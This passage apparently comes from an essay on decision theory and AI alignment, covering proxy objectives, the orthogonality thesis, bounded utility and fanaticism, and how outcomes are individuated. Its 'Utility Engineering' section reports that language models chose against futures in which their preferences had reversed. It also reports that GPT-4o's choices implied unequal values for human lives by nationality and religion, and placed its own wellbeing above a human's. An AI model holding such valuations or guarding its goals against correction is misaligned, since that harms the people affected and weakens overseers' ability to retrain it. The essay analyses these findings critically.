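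We could find a conflict by asking her more questions. If she says that more paperclips are always better, but also that she prefers an even split to having nothing but paperclips, she has contradicted herself. Midas would do the same if someone asked him, before granting his wish, whether he still wanted to be able to eat. The consistency check can therefore expose an omission if we test the stated objective together with the person's other preferences, but it won't find anything wrong with a man who really does prefer gold to food.

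*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) contains a more general result. Suppose a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine a stand-in objective, or proxy, that increases with only J of them. If the machine keeps improving the proxy and eventually settles on one state of the world, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the proxy by trading some of that attribute for more of one that the proxy includes, so it could not have settled yet.

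A second theorem gives conditions that guarantee an eventual loss of real utility. In an example that meets those conditions, the researchers used every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, and the machine eventually did harm every time.

The argument works only when what the objective includes competes with what it omits. Paperclips and medicine compete for the same 100 units. If the owner also cares about a view of the mountains, and making paperclips neither needs the mountains nor obscures them, the machine will leave the view alone. So Russell says only that systems will "often" push omitted variables to extremes.

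The problem also arises among people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates it to Goodhart's law, roughly the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and to the economics of incentives. An employer who can't observe everything her staff do may pay them for what she can count, and they may then neglect their other work.

Wiener was particularly concerned about speed. In his example, a bottle factory is run to maximize productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months ago, he has a huge stock of unsellable bottles and may be bankrupt. In principle he could have switched the factory off at any time, but he didn't know when he should, and the early figures presumably looked excellent.

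### Would a cleverer machine know better?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". More or less any level of intelligence could then be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might still sacrifice a planet to make paperclips. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

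The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and it doesn't imply that they are equally likely or equally easy to build. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand than one with human values.

Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality for two reasons. First, by "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and some philosophers expect more than this from a rational agent. Parfit, for example, thought it irrational to care about all one's future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether Parfit was right, because a man with this indifference could still be excellent at planning. Second, Bostrom wants to predict what machines will do, and a machine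 could be very powerful even if some philosophers would call it irrational.

The thesis implies that we can't rely on a machine's competence to correct its goals. It doesn't imply that maximising paperclips is rational. Parfit could accept the thesis and still say that the machine has no good reason to make paperclips.

Consistency is part of this competence, and it helps an agent whatever its goal. Suppose the sand-counter prefers working on the north beach to the east, the east to the west, and the west to the north. Wherever it is, it prefers another beach, so it keeps moving and never finishes the count. If we remove the cycle from its preferences, it works through the island. It has become more rational by the standards of expected-utility theory and much better at counting sand. When the goal is harmful, this improvement makes things worse for everyone else, as when a paperclip machine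 stops wasting steel on circular trades and has more left for paperclips.

Bostrom also argues that an agent with a clear top goal would protect it. If the agent wants X, and changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change, because it judges the change by its current goals. In 2003 he offered this partly as reassurance, since it implies that a friendly superintelligence would not deliberately stop being friendly. He added that the argument need not apply to humans, who have many competing drives and may have no top goal.

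By 2012 he counted protecting one's goals and staying in existence among several aims that would be useful to agents with almost any final goal. He also listed reasons an agent might change its own final goals, such as to win the trust of partners who can inspect them, or to free the storage space taken up by a part of its utility function that it hardly ever uses. He did not list discovering that the goal was worthless.

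A critic could reply that nobody can fully grasp a fact about what is worth doing without being moved to act on it. Suppose that is true, and suppose a good enough mind would discover such facts just as it would discover the facts of physics. A superintelligence would then learn that paperclips are not worth destroying a planet for, and it would stop making them. Bostrom accepts part of this argument. He wrote in 2003 that, in so far as ethical questions have answers that we can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than we do.

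Hume would reject the argument because he thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone. Bostrom points out that this would support his thesis, but he doesn't want to depend on it. He describes several ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs move it to do. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. Bostrom also considers the claim that anyone who fully understands a moral fact must act on it. He replies that an agent could be flawless at instrumental reasoning and still lack some other faculty that full understanding requires.

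This reply is fair, but it does little to help a moderate Humean, because it leaves open the possibility that the paperclip machine lacks something a fully rational agent would have. That is close to what Parfit would say.

The reply also assumes that a machine can predict and plan without the missing faculty. To manipulate people, a machine must know which considerations will move them, and so must know in detail what they regard as reasons. But knowing what others regard as reasons doesn't always mean being moved by them. An atheist historian, for example, can explain precisely why a medieval monk thought something sinful without feeling any urge to avoid it. A critic who says that anything with this much knowledge has already grasped the reasons would have to show that a good enough predictor can't remain detached in this way, and the objection as it stands gives no argument for that.

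### What language models choose

These agents are imaginary, but researchers have also tried to measure the consistency and content of preferences in real systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and required it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. "Preference" here means a tendency to choose one outcome over another, whether or not the model wants anything.

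Because the answers vary, the researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it is about 84 per cent. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more closely the model resembles an agent with a utility function.

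Larger models fitted better, were more decisive, and had fewer circles in their choices. For three outcomes picked at random, the probability of a circle was below 1 per cent in the largest models. A model that answered at random would produce one a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular.

The researchers also tested choices under uncertainty, using lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. As models grew, the utility their choices implied for a lottery came closer to its expected utility. This held even when the question didn't state the probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest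 fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

By these measures the largest models are fairly consistent, but Mazeika and colleagues call some of the values they found "shocking". The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

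The low rate of circular choices is compatible with the alarming exchange rates, because a ranking of lives by nationality can be perfectly transitive. If the choices had been circular, the researchers could not have calculated meaningful exchange rates from them.

Language models can be sensitive to trivial changes in wording, so Mazeika and colleagues checked these numbers by repeating their questions in seven languages, with typing errors and altered punctuation, with different phrasings, and with labels other than A and B. They also placed the questions inside long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities correlated highly across all these versions. But they report these checks mainly for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the rephrasings they quote still ask for a choice between two options.

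A high correlation across many outcomes is also better evidence for the broad ranking than for the exchange rates. To calculate a rate, the researchers fit a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives of each kind. If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, the number of lives from country 1 that equals one life from country 2 is

N = exp( (b₂ − b₁) / a ).

If a is 0.5, a shift of only 0.35 in one of the b values doubles or halves the rate. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so shifts this large in a few of them would barely affect a correlation over hundreds of outcomes. A stricter test would recalculate the exchange rates for each wording and let the model answer that the lives are equally valuable.

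Another difficulty is that even the best models sometimes chose the same letter regardless of the order in which the outcomes appeared. GPT-4o favoured "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. They average over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and point out that the utility model then predicts choices much better. But averaging would also cancel out a meaningless habit of favouring one letter, so the improvement doesn't show that the habit expresses indifference.

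The broad finding seems more reliable than the specific exchange rates. When forced to choose, the largest of these models ranked many kinds of outcomes in a fairly orderly way, and in the two models checked most thoroughly, the ranking held up under rewording. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exchange rates may not hold for current systems.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar utilities. They suggest this is because developers train large models on much of the same text. Someone who doubts the orthogonality thesis might instead take the similarity as a sign that intelligent minds converge on the same values. But even if greater capability did cause the convergence, that would not show that the shared values were good.

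Another of their results resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals. The larger the model, the more strongly it chose against futures in which its strongest preferences had reversed. The researchers say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes, and they changed one model's preferences without difficulty.

Researchers changed a language model's preferences by training it on votes from a simulated citizens' assembly. Another language model played the part of Americans with profiles drawn from census data, and voted on pairs of outcomes. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The rate at which it chose its own highest-utility option in open-ended questions fell only from 36.6 to 30 per cent, so the training changed what the model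 preferred while preserving most of its tendency to act on its preferences. The researchers chose a citizens' assembly because they thought its values would be more balanced, but the training method didn't require this. They could presumably have used the votes of an assembly that wanted as many paperclips as possible.

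## Values that the axioms do exclude

Suppose Bea takes literally the common saying that a human life has infinite value. She would rather have two dollars than one, but she won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second dollar. Her preferences break the continuity axiom even though wanting to live and wanting money are both ordinary, while the man who prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger need not break any axiom.

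### Continuity and the value of a life

Let A be Bea alive with two dollars, B be Bea alive with one dollar, and C be her death. She has A ≻ B ≻ C, so continuity requires some probability p at which

pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

At p = 1 the mixture is A, which she prefers to B. At any p below 1 it carries some risk of death, so she prefers B. No value of p makes her indifferent.

The same problem arises if we assign a utility of 0 to B, 1 to A and −D to death. A risk r of death is then worth taking for the second dollar if (1 − r) − rD is above 0, which means that r is below 1/(D + 1). If D is about a billion, Bea should accept any risk smaller than about one in a billion. Making D larger shrinks the acceptable risk but never removes it. To refuse every such risk, Bea would need a D greater than every real number, but a utility function assigns only real numbers.

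In *On expected utility*, Carlsmith (2022) asks whether he would accept some tiny risk of dying to eat at a good restaurant rather than a mediocre one. He thinks he would, because the risk can be made far smaller than the one he takes by walking a few blocks to the better restaurant. Most people who call life priceless would also take the walk, which suggests that they value life enormously but not infinitely.

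Someone who did live by the slogan would give survival *lexical priority* over money. She would rank lotteries by the chance of survival, and use expected money only to break ties. Her preferences would be complete and transitive. They would also satisfy independence, because mixing the same third lottery into two others shrinks all the differences between them by the same factor and leaves the same one ahead. Of the four axioms, she would violate only continuity.

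Carlsmith describes a woman who would pay more than $5 to have a gourmet dinner instead of McDonald's, but who prefers McDonald's to any gamble that might end in torture. It is harder to say what is wrong with her preferences than with circular ones, but Carlsmith tries a variant of the money pump. She holds a ticket that gives her the gourmet dinner unless a one-in-a-trillion accident happens, in which case she is tortured. She will pay $5 to exchange it for a guaranteed gourmet dinner, even if we make the accident a trillion times less likely. So she pays $5 for something as close as we like to what she already has. Carlsmith concedes that this argument is weaker than the usual pump, whose victim ends up with *exactly* what he started with. The woman can reply that she paid to remove a risk of torture, which matters to her more than any dinner.

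He also points out that almost everything a person does slightly changes her risk of torture, so she would have to organise her whole life around minimising it. That would be a strange and extreme way to live, but no two of her preferences would conflict as plainly as circular preferences do.

Hume's man meets the condition at p = 0.4, because he finds that chance of destruction exactly as good as a headache. He would fail it if he preferred a headache to any gamble between the end of the world and a scratch, however unlikely the scratch.

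### A lottery with an infinite expectation

A person can also run into trouble when every outcome has a finite utility but there is no highest one. Suppose Carl values each extra year of happy life as much as the last, so that n more years are worth n to him. His utility function is *unbounded*, because whatever number we name, some outcome is worth more. Now toss a coin until it first lands heads. If this takes n tosses, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, Carl gets a prize worth 2ⁿ. The expected utility is

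(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. This is the modern version of the *St Petersburg gamble*, whose prizes were originally sums of money.

If every prize in a gamble gets better, the gamble should get better too. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's "Petrograd" gamble uses the same coin, but each prize is worth one unit more. Carl ought to prefer it, but both gambles have infinite expected utility, so comparing their expected utilities gives him no reason to.

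Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, identify a more basic problem, which involves the principle that one lottery is better than another if it is better than every outcome the other might produce. A St Petersburg ticket is better than any finite prize, and every prize it can pay is finite, so it is better than each of its own outcomes. The principle then implies, absurdly, that the ticket is better than itself. Suppose Carl has one ticket and a stranger has another that depends on a different coin. Before either coin is tossed, Carl has no reason to prefer the stranger's ticket. But he already knows that once his own ticket has paid out, he will want to swap his winnings for the stranger's ticket, whether he has won 2 or 2¹⁰⁰.

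Carl also violates continuity if we include the ticket among his lotteries. He prefers the ticket to a prize worth 4, and that prize to one worth 2. But any mixture of the ticket with the prize worth 2 has infinite expected utility, however small the chance of getting the ticket, so he prefers every such mixture to the prize worth 4.

### Why Savage's axioms imply a bound

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as stated earlier, does not rule Carl out. It covers only lotteries with finitely many prizes, and mixing two of these produces another of the same kind. Each has a finite expected utility, so Carl can rank them all. The St Petersburg ticket has infinitely many possible prizes, so the theorem does not require him to rank it.

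Savage's agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage counts every such assignment as an act, and his axioms require that the states divide finely enough to provide events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If utility is unbounded, the agent therefore has to rank a St Petersburg act. His axiom P7 applies to acts with infinitely many outcomes. Roughly, one act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every outcome the other might produce.

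These assumptions lead to a contradiction. Let G be the St Petersburg act, and let G′ be the same except that its smallest prize is worth 3 instead of 2. G is better than any single prize, because cutting it off after enough tosses leaves a finite gamble that is already better than that prize. G is therefore better than every outcome of G′, so by P7 it is at least as good as G′. The same reasoning shows that G′ is at least as good as G, so the agent must be indifferent between them. But G′ gives a better prize half the time and the same prize otherwise, so Savage's other axioms require the agent to prefer it. To avoid the contradiction, utility must have an upper bound. A similar argument with losses shows that it must also have a lower bound. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published the proof and credited its essence to Savage.

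How much this counts against Carl depends on what we think of Savage's assumptions. One reader of *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a post on LessWrong, first called P7 self-evident, then took it back after thinking about the St Petersburg gamble. Savage also assumes a suspiciously large set of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it in all states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates an objection by Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes to this assumption. It would require an act that brings total bliss to everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

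Other sets of axioms, such as the one in Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975), allow infinite gambles without requiring utility to be bounded. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's “Foundations of Statistics,” and Other Models* (1993) extends Savage's theorem with a condition that relates a gamble to versions of it without the extreme outcomes. This allows an agent with unbounded utility to rank gambles that follow a normal distribution, which has no largest possible value and is common in economics. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* gives the St Petersburg gamble only "second-class" status and excludes worse-behaved infinite gambles. So someone who puts no limit on the value of happy years can't satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but he may still have a consistent way to choose among the gambles he cares about.

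### Tiny chances of enormous goods

If utility is unbounded, any chance above zero of a large enough prize is better than any given sure good, even if every lottery is finite. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) calls this view *fanaticism*, and Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness. Suppose Carl can have a good with utility 1 for certain, or a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a good with utility 10²¹ and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 10, so he takes it, although he is almost certain to get nothing.

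In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, the research might allow vast numbers of blissful lives to exist. Even if the chance that her donation makes the difference is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, she maximises expected value by funding the research, provided that enough lives are at stake and each counts equally. This would still be true if the bednets would save a billion people.

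Bounded utility limits how far a larger prize can make up for a smaller chance of winning it. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a chance p of any prize, with an outcome worth 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of at most p. So a chance below one half can't beat a sure good worth 0.5, however large the prize.

An agent with bounded utility has to refuse some attractive offers. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. If she accepts 50,000 trades, she will have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die that night.

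If she values y more years at y/(y + 100), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it, she does best to stop after the fifth trade.

| Trades accepted | Years of life | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9980 | 0.4990 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9939 |

She would refuse the sixth trade however many years the devil offered. Even a ticket for a trillion trillion years at the same probability would be worth less than 0.999⁶, and her current ticket is worth slightly more than that. Beckstead and Thomas call this *timidity*, and they show that every way of ranking such gambles is timid, reckless or non-transitive. Within expected-utility theory, the choice is whether to put an upper bound on utility.

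### Arguments for and against a bound

The simplest argument for a bound is that fanatical choices seem crazy. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In studies he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and jurors convicted as readily on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. These results are a reason to distrust the feeling that a tiny chance counts for nothing, but they are weaker evidence against the judgement of someone who understands the probability and still objects to giving up a billion lives.

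The philosopher Bradley Monton also argues that maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of independent gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds like these. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people choose for themselves. In moral choices, he says, countless people are making decisions, and if they all maximise expected value, even fanatical gambles will eventually succeed. But this requires the gambles to be independent, and Carlsmith points out that failures are often correlated. If an asteroid isn't heading for Earth, everyone working to deflect it will have wasted their effort. Donations to the positronium research are correlated in the same way, because they will all fail if the universe has the wrong structure.

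Fanatics also violate continuity if they think an infinite good is possible. Suppose Carl thinks there is some chance of an endless happy life. He already prefers a tiny chance of enough finite years to any sure number of years. Endless life is better still, so he must also prefer the same tiny chance of endless life, and he would give up all his remaining years for any chance of it above zero. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. Bea's attitude to death breaks continuity in the same way, but with an infinitely bad outcome instead of an infinitely good one.

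On the other side, Beckstead and Thomas argue that a bound on utility makes our choices depend on things we can't affect. Suppose Dora values x happy lives at x/(x + 1 million). She can take a 50 per cent chance of creating a trillion lives, worth about 0.5 to her, or a 0.1 per cent chance of creating a billion, worth about 0.001. Suppose also that an unreachable galaxy contains a billion happy lives in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed, and that the second option would succeed only when the galaxy is empty. When the first option succeeds, the total is already close to the limit, so the trillion lives add only about 0.001, and the option is now worth about 0.0005. The second option is still worth about 0.001. Dora should therefore prefer the 0.1 per cent chance of a billion lives, because of people whom neither option affects.

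Bounding utility doesn't stop an agent from favoring long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine historians in a utopia who can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrific past. If the past was good, total utility is already near its upper bound, and further benefits add almost nothing. A bounded agent may therefore pass up a modest benefit to everyone alive to help a few people in the unlikely event that the conspiracy theory is true.

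These are serious drawbacks, but the principle behind the galaxy argument, that adding the same distant lives to two options never changes which is better, also has a problem. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) tests it with three gambles for happy lives. Someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads, on toss n, and also tosses a separate bonus coin.

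| Gamble | Lives if the bonus coin lands heads | Lives if it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X | 1 | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Y | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 | 1 |

W gives a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. X and Y each give a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. W is clearly better than either. If distant lives never matter, then W here and a copy of W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always produce 2 × 2ⁿ lives, as many as the two copies of W, so the two arrangements can't differ in value if only the number of happy lives matters.

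Russell shows more generally that the principle is inconsistent with fanaticism, so a fanatic can't use it without restriction. Restricted versions support fanaticism if we add stronger assumptions, and Russell leaves the question open, remarking that all the consistent views are "very strange". In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends a related argument against Russell and Zachary Goodsell. According to that argument, opponents of fanaticism must let events in the distant past affect their choices. Russell's contradiction also requires gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Dora's choice has only a few, and the contradiction doesn't make her preference for the 0.1 per cent chance any less odd.

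Carlsmith tentatively guesses that bounded utility is the answer, though he says he doesn't expect to like it. His guess seems about right for someone who accepts Savage's axioms. For anyone who doesn't, the arguments about fanaticism are about which strange choices are easiest to accept, and neither side has shown that the other's preferences over ordinary finite gambles are inconsistent.

### What an agent can keep

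If we accept both continuity and a bound on utility, we can object to a donor who lets a billion people die for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a better future, a choice many people would call insane. But we must also object to much more respectable views. Utilitarians usually hold that improving a million lives is a million times as good as improving one, and they can't combine this with expected-value maximisation if utility is bounded. Wilkinson notes that several rival moral theories also put no limit on value. Many people who follow no particular moral theory think that saving a second million lives matters as much as saving the first, whereas on Dora's scale the first million is worth 0.5 and the second only 0.17.

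The paperclip machine needs only a small adjustment. If it values c paperclips at c/(c + 1 million) instead of c, it still prefers more paperclips to fewer, and will still demolish a town if that is certain to produce more of them. But once it can be sure of a million paperclips, it won't give them up for a gamble with less than an even chance of success.

The same adjustment works for any goal. If u is an unbounded utility function with no negative values, u/(1 + u) ranks sure outcomes in the same order and never reaches 1. Bea can satisfy the axioms just as easily by assigning 1 to being alive with two dollars, 0.999999999 to being alive with one, and 0 to death. She still prefers life to death and two dollars to one, but she will now risk her life for the second dollar if the chance of death is less than one in a billion. Hume's man needs no change, since his utilities already run from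 0 to 1.

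## How the description of outcomes decides what is inconsistent

When Anna was deciding how to get to dinner, we gave her three outcomes: on time and dry, late and dry, and on time and soaked. If she also minds missing the birthday toast, that list is too short, because "late and dry" covers two outcomes that she values differently. We can't learn this from the axioms, because they apply to preferences over outcomes that somebody has already listed. Preferences that conflict on a short list may be consistent on a longer one.

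### How finely to describe an outcome

Savage thought that the description of an outcome should cover everything that might happen to the person. Thoma gives a more precise rule from the decision theorist James Joyce, that a description has left something out if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some circumstance to the same outcome without it. Thoma's example is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She would value "life on a boat, no storm damage" differently depending on how much money she had, so she needs a separate outcome for each amount. Jeffrey went further and included the act and the state of the world in the description, so that two different acts can never have the same outcome.

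Nobody could make decisions with lists this long. Joyce lets people use a shorter list if they have good reason to believe it would lead them to the same choice. A more serious problem is that longer lists make the axioms easier to satisfy. If no outcome can occur twice, nobody's behaviour can reveal preferences that run in a circle.

In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain programme. But when the researchers described the same programmes by the number of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of none and a two-thirds chance of 600), most people chose the gamble.

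These choices are inconsistent if an outcome is only the number of survivors. Someone who sincerely thought that saving a person differed in value from that person's not dying would distinguish more outcomes, and the choices would then be consistent. It is hard to believe that anyone thinks this, but our doubt comes from what we know about people, not from the axioms.

### Maurice's holidays and the last apple

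Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example of Broome's in which the longer list is easier to defend. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and sit at home. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, so he doesn't feel like a coward then.) If H is home, R is Rome and M is mountaineering, his preferences are

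H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H,

which is a circle.

Maurice can reply that "home" is two outcomes, because staying at home instead of going to Rome is pleasant, while staying at home instead of going mountaineering is cowardly. Once we list them separately, a utility function can represent his preferences.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home instead of Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home instead of mountaineering | 0 |

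Maurice makes the same three choices as before, and each time he takes the option with the higher number. His preferences are no longer circular, although nothing about him has changed.

The economist Amartya Sen has a similar example about a dinner guest. A friend lets you choose between two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You choose a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. These preferences look circular. But taking the big apple and leaving your friend an orange is a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving your friend the small one. If we list these outcomes separately, your choices are no longer inconsistent.

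Most people would accept both explanations. The trouble is that the method works just as well without a good explanation. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who can buy shares in Fiat, Renault or Volkswagen and whose only objective is a high return. He likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, hates Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, and hates Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. These preferences look silly, but if we divide Fiat in two, we get

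Fiat instead of Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat instead of Volkswagen,

which satisfies transitivity.

We can describe any pattern of choices between pairs as maximising utility, however many options there are. We label each option with the alternative to it, so that "x instead of y" and "x instead of z" are different outcomes. Each labelled outcome then appears in only one of the choices that the person could actually face. We assign utility 1 to the outcome he chooses from each pair and 0 to the one he rejects, so he maximises utility in every choice, whatever he chose. Broome calls this the *emptiness problem*, because a requirement that every pattern of choices satisfies seems to require nothing.

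The other axioms have the same problem. Suppose Anna prefers a train ticket to a bus ticket, but prefers a coin toss between the bus ticket and an umbrella to a coin toss between the train ticket and an umbrella. This violates independence. She might explain that getting the umbrella would upset her more if she had just missed the train ticket. We can then assign utilities of 10 to the train ticket, 9 to the bus ticket, 3 to an umbrella after missing the bus ticket and 0 to an umbrella after missing the train ticket. The coin toss with the bus ticket is now worth 6 and the other is worth 5, so her preferences fit expected-utility theory.

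Even Bea, who won't take any risk of death for a second dollar, can deny that she violates continuity by saying that two dollars won by gambling with her life are worth less to her than one dollar won safely. She assigns a utility of 0.9 to being alive with one dollar, 0.5 to being alive with two dollars after risking her life, and 0 to death. Any such gamble is then worth at most 0.5, so she refuses them all.

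### Broome's argument against the moderate Humean

Broome uses the emptiness problem to argue that moderate Humeans can't forbid some sets of preferences while permitting every preference on its own:

1. If a person may distinguish outcomes however he likes, every pattern of choices satisfies transitivity. Transitivity then forbids nothing that anyone could do.
2. To prevent this, there must be some pairs of outcomes between which rationality does not permit a preference.
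3. A rule of this kind condemns individual preferences because of their content. It might, for example, forbid Herb to prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to "Fiat instead of Volkswagen", whatever else he prefers.
4. A Humean thinks that no individual preference is irrational, so she can't accept the rule.
5. She therefore has to accept that rationality permits any pattern of choices, which makes her an extreme Humean. If she accepts the rule instead, she is no longer a Humean.

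Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, says the argument shows that we can't sustain the view that reason assesses means but not ends.

According to *Can a Humean be moderate?*, moderate Humeans accept the axioms and also think it is irrational to prefer one act to another if the other leads to a result you like better and you have no intrinsic preference between the acts. This second constraint has a similar loophole. If Anna takes the bus despite preferring the result of cycling, she can say that she likes taking the bus for its own sake. An observer may not believe her, but a Humean can't tell her that liking it is irrational.

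Broome suggests two ways to close the loophole in transitivity. His *principle of individuation* says we may count two outcomes as different only if they differ by a *justifier*, which is a difference that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His *requirement of indifference* lets us distinguish as many outcomes as we like, but says a person must be indifferent between any two that don't differ by a justifier.

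Suppose the identity of the company whose shares Herb turned down is not a justifier. Under the principle of individuation, Fiat is then a single outcome, and Herb's preferences are circular, as they were originally. Under the requirement of indifference, there may be two Fiat outcomes, but he has to be indifferent between them. He prefers the first to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the second, so by transitivity he prefers the first Fiat outcome to the second. His preferences are therefore inconsistent under either principle.

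Broome regards the two remedies as essentially the same condition, but they put the judgement about content in different places. The principle of individuation leaves the four axioms unchanged and restricts the outcomes to which we apply them. The requirement of indifference acts as a fifth axiom. Unlike the other four, it doesn't apply to all outcomes in the same way, because we need to know what two outcomes are before we can say whether the difference between them matters.

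Maurice may pass the test that Herb fails. For Broome, a difference between two outcomes counts as a justifier if it makes one of them better. If it is cowardly to stay at home instead of going mountaineering, that makes staying at home worse, and Maurice is entitled to his longer list of outcomes.

Filipović thinks it is hard to say which differences qualify. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but he expects to spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly doing that after turning down real ones. To decide whether this is a justifier, we have to know whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse. But that seems to depend on whether it is rational for Maurice to treat the outcomes differently, which is what we were trying to find out. Filipović also asks why, if feeling silly counts, Herb's hatred of Fiat in the company of Volkswagen doesn't.

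A defender of Broome could reply that an unpleasant feeling makes a person's day worse whatever causes it. Perhaps Herb is entitled to choose his shares to avoid the feeling, but then he doesn't care only about returns. This reply accounts for Herb's case, but it also implies that anyone with strong enough feelings about every pairing is entitled to choose in a circle.

Filipović also points out that what counts as cowardly depends on a person's circumstances and culture. Two people might therefore have the same preferences for the same reasons, and only one of them would be rational. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the axioms are universal laws of thought. It also makes transitivity harder to defend as self-evident, because preferences now have to be transitive under the correct description of the outcomes, and that requirement isn't obvious, at least until someone explains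 which description is correct.

### Choices that nobody could face

In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) writes that Humeanism has "very strong attractions". He tries to save it by finding something that transitivity forbids even if people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like.

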